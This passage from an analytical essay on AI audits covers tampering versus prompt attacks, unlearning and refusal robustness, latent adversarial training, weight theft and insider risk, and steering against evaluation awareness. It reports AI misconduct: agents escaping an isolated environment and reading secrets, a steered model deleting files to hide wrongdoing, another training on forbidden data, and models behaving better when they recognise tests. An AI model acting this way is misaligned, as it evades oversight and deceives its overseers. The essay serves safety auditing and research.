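| Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU, which disturbs activations on the chosen subject | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| ELM, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
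| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looked best before the attacks. Che and colleagues scored each method by how much hazardous knowledge it removed, minus the loss of general ability. For this model, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 0.70 to 0.26, and a weighted average of three general tests fell by about 0.01. The score was therefore

$$\frac{(0.70 - 0.26) - 0.01}{0.70 - 0.25} \approx 0.96,$$

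where 1 would mean that the model could only guess about hazardous biology and had lost nothing else. The best text attack then recovered 2 of the 44 lost percentage points. The best tampering attack recovered 40.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also contributed a text attack and kept it secret from the researchers who built the defended models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

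Fine-tuning was also quick. Che and colleagues report 16 steps, although their own list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50. In their most striking result, a single training step on a batch of 64 passages about *non-hazardous* biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is far too little material to have taught the model the answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Only TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning.

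Che and colleagues tabulated the accuracy gained by each attack on each model, then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying patterns that could reproduce the table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, which suggests that the 11 attacks worked in related ways.

However, most of the models were snapshots from eight training runs and resembled one another, so the 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. The two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered the most knowledge, but the strongest pattern also separated them from the other nine attacks, so they were the least like text attacks.

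Results under pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text tracked results under text attacks more closely. Models that regained knowledge after pruning or this fine-tuning also tended to regain it under prompts, including the Institute's secret one. To measure how much tampering adds, Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under text attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, which raised the explained variation from about 59% to 69%.

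This gain is modest and applied only to the worst case. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average result under text attacks. Che and colleagues think the experiment understates tampering's value, because the known text attacks resemble one another more than a new one would. However, success under tampering on one set of biology questions poorly predicted results on a different biology test from the Institute.

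The evidence on refusals is weaker. Che and colleagues tested nine existing versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of five text attacks on all eight refusing models, but with so few models there was no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the text attacks. Tampering results did correlate with results from Cascade, a commercial text attack from Haize Labs that uses several messages. But tampering generally did no better than Cascade, so it didn't provide an upper bound in that comparison.

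All the models in both experiments came from a single eight-billion-parameter original, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

### Safety margin or false alarm

After representation rerouting, text inputs brought the model to 28% and tampering brought it to 66%. The tampering result was a useful early warning if some untried prompt could reach 60%. But if no prompt can get much past 30%, an auditor who counts the 66% against a text-only product raises a false alarm.

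An auditor can't estimate what prompts could do by dividing a tampering result by a fixed factor, because the ratio between the two varies. With ELM, tampering recovered about three times as many points as text (47 against 14), and with representation rerouting it recovered 20 times as many. The comparison is also looser than when engineers design a building for several times its expected load. They are adding more of the same force by a known multiple, while fine-tuning changes the model itself.

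The two kinds of test can rank defences differently. Representation rerouting did better than RMU against text attacks (28% vs. 34%) but worse against tampering (66% vs. 57%). The tampering scores alone would mislead a developer choosing between them for a text-only product.

The 28% figure may still be too low, because the text attacks in the biology experiment used a single message and had to work on every question, whereas a real user can hold a conversation and tailor each request. Cascade's results suggest that the extra messages matter. Tampering also may not always give the maximum score, since the best text attack on the original Llama 3 scored 75%, slightly more than the best tampering attack at 71%.

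### The proof that no prompt matches a steered state

Mishra and colleagues object specifically to drawing conclusions about prompts from steering. A model with a limited context window can receive only a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one set of activations. These sets are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Adding a steering vector moves the activations away from one of these points, and they will almost certainly not land exactly on another.

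The proof makes this precise. For a steered prompt and any candidate prompt, let $\tilde{r}_i$ be the steered activation at one position and $r'_k$ the candidate's normal activation at another. The squared distance between them depends on the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'_k(\Theta) - \tilde{r}_i(\Theta) \rVert^2.$$

An exact match means that $g(\Theta) = 0$. Mishra and colleagues assume that the model's components are analytic functions, so a Taylor series describes each one near every point. Then $g$ is analytic too, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of negligible size. They therefore only need to construct one setting of the weights for which the two activations differ, and they do this for each kind of prompt pair. If the weights start from ordinary random values, the probability of a match is zero. They use an earlier result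 to extend this to models after a finite amount of training.

The theorem covers the usual steering vectors if the prompts used to make them vary in length and wording. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers and may store weights at low precision. Mishra and colleagues don't settle that case theoretically, though a model with weights rounded to four bits behaved the same way in their experiments.

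Those experiments used three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. One steering vector suppressed refusal and another gave the model an "evil" persona, and the researchers tested each on ten prompts. They ran an algorithm that tries every token in the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When the researchers made it choose the nearest tokens anyway, it mostly returned the original prompt, which the model answered normally.

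The algorithm covers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered in front of a new request. The added examples moved the activations farther from the steered ones. An automated prompt optimiser and prefixes of up to 15 soft tokens also failed to reproduce the steered responses.

The soft-token failure shows that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no suitable input exists. The theorem doesn't cover soft tokens, and Kuratov's experiments suggest that a suitable prefix very probably existed and that the search missed it. A search over real tokens could miss a harmful prompt in the same way.

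### Other routes to the same behaviour

The theorem is about internal states, but users of a text product are harmed or helped by what the model writes. By the same proof, even a steering vector too small to change a single word of the answer would put the model into a state that no prompt can reach.

Mishra and colleagues' experiments include prompts that produce much the same behaviour as steering, but with different activations. When told to copy a steered response, a one-billion-parameter Llama reproduced it word for word, yet its activations didn't match the steered ones. The prompt supplied the content, so this wasn't a real jailbreak. Prompts with 32 or 64 answered examples are a better case, because the model often stopped refusing even though its activations had moved farther from the steered state.

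Their comparison of attacks on seven models supports the same conclusion. In six of the models, steering succeeded on at least 98% of harmful requests, and forcing the first word also worked on most of them. An auditor who had treated steering as a warning about this simpler attack, which some interfaces allow, would have been right about six of the seven models.

The exception was the hardened Llama 3. Before hardening, the model failed on 93% of requests with the forced first word and 99% with steering. Afterwards, it failed on 0% and 91%. An auditor who looked only at steering would have missed the improvement against the forced first word. This difference is Mishra and colleagues' best evidence for reporting the two results separately.

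They also leave open whether a prompt could come *close* to a steered state. A near match might be enough, since small differences in activations often leave the next token unchanged. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study a related question at the level of a single attention head, one of the components that let a model draw on earlier text. The head's output is a weighted average,

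$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the information at position $j$ and $a_j$ the weight it receives. Adding a token to the prompt adds a term to both sums. Steering an existing token changes that token's weight and information together. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, the right vector makes one steered token do the combined work of the original token and the added one. The head's output is then exactly the same.

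If later activations differ from the one used to construct the vector, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from a set where the match holds. Longer prompts are generally harder to imitate. The proof covers one layer and holds the surrounding activations fixed. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that a whole steered model can match a prompted one.

Their proof shows that a suitable steering edit can imitate part of a given prompt's effect. An auditor who has broken a model by steering needs the reverse, a prompt that imitates the edit, and the proof doesn't provide one.

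Ordinary steering also imitates prompting poorly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an added instruction changes a model's activations by subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. They then trained small add-ons to predict the right strength for each token, and these generally steered better than existing methods. For an auditor, edits of this kind would be a more realistic substitute for prompts because they are based on the measured effect of a real prompt.

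### Training against attacks that no user could make

Developers can use tampering to improve a model as well as to test it. In latent adversarial training, an automated attacker disturbs the model's activations during training, and the model learns to behave well anyway. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aim to prevent failures that developers haven't thought of, and they state that they are not worried about an attacker with access to activations.

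Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns an input $x_i$ into activations, $g$ the part that turns activations into an answer, and $y_i$ the desired answer. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The attacker picks the disturbance $\delta_i$, up to size $\epsilon$, that maximizes the error $L$. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

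In 2024, two years before Mishra's theorem, Casper, Schulze and colleagues noted that real inputs can't produce every internal state. They saw this as an advantage, because an attack on activations can reach failures that a search through inputs would miss. But they kept each disturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples, to avoid irrelevant regions.

Their results were encouraging for images and mixed for text. They planted hidden triggers in Llama 2 and tried to remove them without using the triggers in training. Latent adversarial training did better than adversarial training on embeddings with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, both methods entrenched the hidden behaviour. An auditor should therefore test a model after such training rather than assume it helped.

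In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attack more specific by having the attacker push the model towards a particular harmful answer while training pushed it towards a refusal. They combined this with attacks on embeddings and tested the result against text attacks. The hardened Llama 3 in Mishra's comparison came from this work.

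| Text attack | Original Llama 3 | Refusal training alone | With training against internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix chosen with gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus such a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The added training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about two and a half points. It disturbed only embeddings and activations and used none of the four attacks in the table, yet all four became less successful. This is stronger support for the stress-test argument than a correlation between attacks. Training the model to resist internal disturbances also made it more resistant to adversarial prompts, so the two kinds of failure must have something in common.

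The table also qualifies Mishra's result of zero. The hardened model resisted one forced first word, but other attacks that control the start of the answer sometimes worked. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automated grader counted some unsuccessful attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. But they also manually broke the model with ordinary prompts. Steering had pointed to a weakness that text could exploit, though doing so with text was much harder than steering suggested.

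A model trained against activation attacks still failed under Mishra's steering, probably because it had not trained on that kind of attack. Its training limited the size of each disturbance and applied it only to the positions of the prompt, while the steering shifted every position, including those of the answer. This problem is also familiar from text attacks.

Later work has been less optimistic about latent adversarial training. In Che's biology experiment, the RMU model trained this way did worse than the plain one under both text and tampering attacks. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that the training needs more than 150,000 examples and can badly reduce a model's usefulness. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a more efficient version, tested on text classifiers but not yet on models that generate free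 text. Casper, a co-author of both 2024 papers, says in his 2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that the method helped but did not solve the problem as he had hoped.

### Passing means more than failing

If a model withstood fine-tuning, pruning, and attacks on its embeddings and activations while keeping its general abilities, that would be good evidence that text users can't bring out the behaviour either. Fine-tuning outperformed known prompts on almost every model in the biology experiment, so a prompt that succeeded where fine-tuning failed would be unusual. Casper argues that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for hosted models, meaning a structured argument that they are safe enough.

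A failure supports a much weaker conclusion about text users. Nearly every model fails, so failing does little to distinguish models that a prompt could break from models that no prompt could break. Casper estimates that the most resistant models available withstand a few dozen fine-tuning examples, and all seven models in Mishra's comparison failed under steering.

Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that 99% of the models that some prompt can break also fail under tampering, and so do 90% of the models that no prompt can break. A failure multiplies the odds that a harmful prompt exists by

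$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1,$$

while a pass multiplies them by

$$\frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.1.$$

An auditor who began at 50% would move to about 52% after a failure and about 9% after a pass. The real rates are unknown and depend on the attack. If a milder attack broke few of the models that are safe from prompts, a model's failure under it would be more informative. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text are the best candidates so far, since their results tracked those of text attacks.

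A pass, too, covers only the behaviour and attacks that the auditor tested, at the strength and number of attempts used. It also means little unless the model still works. TAR's 36% in the biology experiment was the best result under tampering, but it is weak evidence of safety because the model can barely write.

For failures, Hubinger's post offers a better way to think about severity. The post considers descriptions of possible situations instead of complete inputs, and approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use as

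$$\max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha),$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that situation $\alpha$ arises. A steering test measures something like the second factor, how the model behaves once it is in a given state. It gives no estimate of the first. For an exact steered state, Mishra's theorem puts the first factor at zero for text users, but the same harmful behaviour may follow from other states that prompts can reach.

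An auditor who finds such a failure in a text-only product can use it to direct the search for prompts. If fine-tuning restores hazardous biology knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned, the auditor knows the knowledge is still there and can spend more of the remaining time on biology, using longer conversations and requests tailored to each question. A prompt that elicits the knowledge would count directly against the product. If the search finds none, the auditor can report that the knowledge survived and how much effort went into trying to elicit it through text.

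## Insiders and stolen weights

Limiting customers to text does not limit the people who build and run the model. Some employees retrain it or edit its activations as part of their jobs. Contractors who rate its answers may work with fewer filters than the public. Staff at cloud companies maintain the machines that hold the weights, and a few outside evaluators have almost as much access as employees. Someone who steals the weights can do anything they like with the copy.

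AI models may belong on this list too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model working inside a government agency can pose the same insider risk as a human employee if its goals differ from what its developers intended, and that agencies' programmes for detecting insider threats have not yet adapted.

Some of these insiders could cause the steering and fine-tuning failures that customers of a text product cannot. How much such a failure matters depends on how likely someone is to have this access and what they do with it.

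### Copying, altering and private use

Copying the weights turns a hosted model into an open-weight one for whoever holds the copy. The provider's filters and account monitoring don't apply to the copy, and the provider can't get it back. The original keeps running as before, so customers notice nothing.

Altering the deployed model affects the customers instead. An insider could weaken refusals for everyone, or plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue. The company can undo this by restoring a clean copy once it notices the change. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the deployed weights with one taken at the time of the audit would reveal altered weights, but not altered software attached to the model, such as the tampered interpretability tool that Ahlers and colleagues built. Hardware faults can also alter weights.

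An insider can also privately run a version with the safeguards removed, without changing the product. They get much the same answers as a thief would, but only while their access lasts, and the company may have logs of what they asked.

Companies can overlook this kind of access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Securing the weights would not have prevented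 this, because the contractors needed only an API key.

### RAND's security levels

Assessments of the risk of theft usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

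| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary access controls, reputable cloud services |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tighter control over who can reach the weights, software that makes copying harder, an insider-threat programme |
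| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

Insider threats first appear at SL3, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a company that has only reached SL2. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's computer or can impersonate an employee. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

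They disagreed even more about state attackers. Some thought that SL3 would keep everyone out, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In most of its analysis, RAND also assumes that the attacker is foreign. A company would have a much harder time protecting its weights from its own country's intelligence services if they were prepared to use state power at home.

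An auditor cannot determine the yearly chance of theft from a security level. RAND scored how feasible each attack was, but only for a single operation against a company with only SL1 protection. The chance that at least one operation succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

RAND also limited the study to theft, copying and imitation of weights, and left out attacks that alter a model. Many of the same controls help against both, since an employee who can't reach the weights can't change them either. But an auditor checking whether the deployed model is the one that was tested needs separate evidence of who can replace it, who approves changes, and how the company would notice an unapproved change.

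### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced stronger protection for weights with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company's policy had promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

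*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, argues that the company was probably not keeping even this promise. The post interprets "corporate espionage teams" as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell access to Claude through their clouds. Whether or not that reading is right, checking Anthropic's controls over its own employees won't show an auditor what a cloud company's staff could access.

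The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends that once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, developers should have security at roughly SL4, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should also be able to show that a malicious insider with the highest level of access, even the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe.

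Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its plans for that later stage include researching defences against the best-resourced attackers and logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These plans are sensible, but in making them Anthropic is not claiming that its weights are already safe from a state or a determined insider.

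OpenAI's public claims are less specific. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) promised further controls on access to model weights but did not say how many people had access or what level of attacker the controls should stop. In November 2026, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states.

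Outside estimates of developers' security levels are rough. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. By RAND's definitions, a developer moving from SL2 to SL3 would have only partial protection against its own staff. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been working to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that companies could adopt.

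### The alleged recording attempt at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record private conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September. The engineer had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates.

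Prosecutors say the former OpenAI worker was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. They have not said what he meant to do with the recordings. His lawyers dispute the claim that he was about to flee the country. They say his family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought tickets more than two weeks before the alleged recording began, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

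The charge concerns speech rather than weights, so more useful evidence for an auditor comes from what former employees and others then told Reuters about access inside the company, in a story AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred spies, but AI agents can now search that much material. The engineer had also allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

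OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. If so, broad access to code did not mean broad access to weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but research know-how exists in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. They consider it reasonable for a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2.

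DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access. The case is also a reason to distrust a list of permissions, because the engineer, if the allegations are true, entered a room he had no authority to enter. An auditor should therefore find out what employees are able to do as well as what the rules allow.

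### Known leaks

RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, so whoever leaked it did not have to break into Meta's servers.

In 2024, the Department of Justice accused a Google employee of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. Neither that accusation nor the one at OpenAI amounts to a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

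A clean public record would be weak evidence of security. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Weighing theft against text failures

An auditor has to compare an unlikely theft with text attacks that anyone can try at any time. A reasonable way to do this is to add up the expected harm over the different levels of access:

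$$E = \sum_a P(a) \times P(F \mid a) \times D_a.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the chance that someone who would misuse the model gains access level $a$ within a year, $P(F \mid a)$ is the chance that the model then fails, and $D_a$ is the damage if it does. To avoid counting the same harm twice, $D_a$ should include only damage that the attacker could not have caused with less access.

For text, $P(a)$ is close to 1, because anyone can open an account. The failure rate has to cover a whole year of use, not just one request. If one request in a billion gets seriously dangerous help and users send 50 million a year, the chance of at least one such failure is

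$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{50{,}000{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

The following table uses this figure for two imaginary products. All the numbers are invented, and the unit of damage is arbitrary.

| Product and route | Chance of access in a year | Chance of failure given access | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, theft | 2% | 90% | 1,000 | 18 |
| Frontier model, text | 100% | 5% | 100 | 5 |
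| Bank's assistant, theft | 2% | 90% | 20 | 0.36 |
| Bank's assistant, text | 100% | 5% | 100 | 5 |

The frontier model contains a great deal of information about biological weapons. A customer who gets past its refusals may receive a few dangerous answers before the provider closes the account, while a thief can question an altered copy indefinitely. Theft therefore contributes more than three times as much expected harm as text attacks, despite its low probability.

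The bank's assistant is a lightly adapted open model that can move customers' money. A stolen copy has no connection to the accounts and offers little that the thief couldn't have downloaded for free. But a text attack on the live assistant could empty an account. With the same 2% chance of theft, text attacks here contribute about 14 times as much expected harm as theft.

Nobody knows the true chance of theft, but we can calculate how high it must be for theft to outweigh text. For the frontier model, the threshold is a yearly chance of $5 / (0.9 \times 1{,}000) \approx 0.6\%$. For the bank's assistant, it is $5 / (0.9 \times 20) \approx 28\%$, so readers can disagree widely about the bank's security and still agree that text matters more.

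The risk of theft also accumulates. A 2% yearly chance comes to about 10% over five years, since $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$. The damage from a theft may shrink over the same period as better open models appear.

Theft can make the text product less safe, because a thief can use the stolen copy to find text that also breaks the hosted model. A provider that discovers a theft should therefore expect more failures from text inputs, and an auditor who treats theft and text attacks as independent will underestimate the total risk.

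A small chance of catastrophe can add as much to the sum as a larger chance of a moderate loss. People who especially want to avoid catastrophes should look at the separate terms as well as the total.

### Model audits and security audits

Some auditors would leave insiders and thieves to a security audit, because anyone who can write to a model's weights can retrain it, and existing defences do not reliably prevent this. A hosted model's protection against such people is control over access. Checking that control takes expertise in network, physical and personnel security, which someone who tests language models may not have.

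The objection is that a model audit that assumes the weights are secure relies on something the auditors never checked. Such assumptions do fail. In July 2026, OpenAI test agents broke out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's February assessment missed the contractor platforms, even though the employees who wrote it knew the company's systems better than a visiting auditor would.

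Security auditors can estimate the $P(a)$ term in the sum, and model auditors can estimate $P(F \mid a)$ and much of $D_a$. A finding that half of all tampering attacks succeed doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt one, and a finding of SL3 security doesn't measure what a thief would gain. Splitting the work makes sense as long as someone combines the results. Anthropic took a step toward combining them by including an appendix on weight security in its February Risk Report.

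The two audits also have to cover the same copies of the model. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API, and machines run by another organisation. Excellent security on the API's servers gives little protection if researchers keep a less secure copy elsewhere.

The claim that "no model withstands its owner" also holds better for refusals than for knowledge the model lacks, and it leaves out how much insiders' resources differ. An employee who can only submit small, logged training jobs can do less than a thief who has a copy of the weights and years to work on it. The company could use a tampering test limited to such jobs to find out whether that employee's access is dangerous.

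Some developers might argue that good evidence of security makes tampering tests unnecessary. There is a sound version of this argument. Since no failure rate can exceed 1,

$$P(a) \times P(F \mid a) \times D_a \le P(a) \times D_a.$$

If the chance of access is low enough, the expected harm is small even if the model always fails. Suppose the public would tolerate one unit of expected harm a year from theft of the frontier model in the example. With damage of 1,000 units, the yearly chance of theft would have to be 0.1% or less.

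That would be very hard to demonstrate from experience. If the yearly chance of theft is $q$, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1 - q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. Ten companies with three years each without a theft would rule out only yearly chances above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out yearly chances above 0.1% would take about 3,000 company-years without a theft. These figures also assume that the companies are alike and that they would notice every theft. A developer claiming such a low chance would have to rely on the design of its defences and on outside attempts to break them.

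The argument also needs a value for $D_a$, which inspecting locks and permissions can't provide. Someone has to test what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Anthropic's policy depends on the same information, since it recommends stronger security as models become more capable. An auditor with evidence of security doesn't need to measure how long the refusals survive an attack, because it is safe to assume that a thief will remove them, but the auditor still needs to test the model without them.

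## Activation edits that make a test look less like a test

Tampering tests are justified because thieves, insiders and fine-tuning customers could tamper with a model. Auditors also edit activations with no attacker in mind, because a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in use, which would make the audit's inputs unrepresentative. They suppress the internal signs of recognition, hoping to see behaviour closer to what users will get.

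Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in what the model writes, such as a remark that a scenario seems staged, and in its activations, which may differ between tests and ordinary requests even when the model writes nothing about testing. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

### What recognition does to an audit

Models that say they are in a test rarely go on to do anything harmful, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that the company published with that model in 2025. An auditor could discard those runs and score the rest, but this works only if a model that recognises a test always mentions it. It may also leave very little data. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a set of 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity for misconduct. The model mentioned a test more than 80% of the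 time and never misbehaved. Fewer than 20 runs would therefore survive the cull, and even 20 clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true misbehaviour rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

Some evaluators have given up on such tests. Anthropic declined to give full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model so often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

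### Building and subtracting the vector

An auditor starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test or real use. In one of Anthropic's pairs, the first prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user. As with a refusal vector, the auditor takes the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, $v$, measured at the last token of each. The auditor then steers the model away from the test-like activations by subtracting $\lambda v$ at every position while the model works through the audit's scenarios. Anthropic used a single pair for each vector, and Heidari and colleagues averaged over 16 pairs.

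The auditor then compares how often the model misbehaves with no edit, with $v$ subtracted, and with random vectors of the same length subtracted instead. The random vectors serve as a control because a large enough edit in any direction might impair the model and cause misbehavior.

The strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose because a weak edit has no visible effect and a strong one makes the model incoherent. Anthropic tuned it by hand, aiming for the largest effect without serious damage, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. This tuning favours dramatic results, which is another reason to give the random vectors the same strength.

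### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments

Anthropic tried 14 vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts, and the other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, including "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on the company's misconduct tests during the model's training, so Anthropic already suspected that they were related to recognizing tests.

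| Test | Unedited runs that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unedited | Misbehaviour, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, all 14 vectors made the model mention testing much less often. Most produced misbehaviour rates of zero or between 1% and 5%. The maximum was 8–9%, so quoting Anthropic's result as "8%" reports only the most effective of the 14 vectors. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour.

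That control is a fairer comparison for some vectors than for others, because Anthropic gave every feature vector the same length but left the four prompt-pair vectors at their original lengths. A prompt-pair vector could therefore have had a larger effect partly because it was longer.

In one scenario, an AI assistant has been passing a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the assistant could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unedited Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them and did not mention a test. With the testing-versus-conversation vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the edited model wrote no reasoning about whether it should delete the files, which was unusual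 for misbehaviour in unedited runs. Anthropic acknowledged that the edit might simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

The company also edited the model's activations during 50 longer automated audit conversations with another AI. Several vectors increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model wrote that training a content filter on user data marked "do not use" broke the rules, then did it anyway. In most of the new failures, as in this one, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own.

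Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Without any edit, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 stayed below those rates under every edit. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits and sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate on the 100 scenarios. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation where it lacked the context to tell a test from real use.

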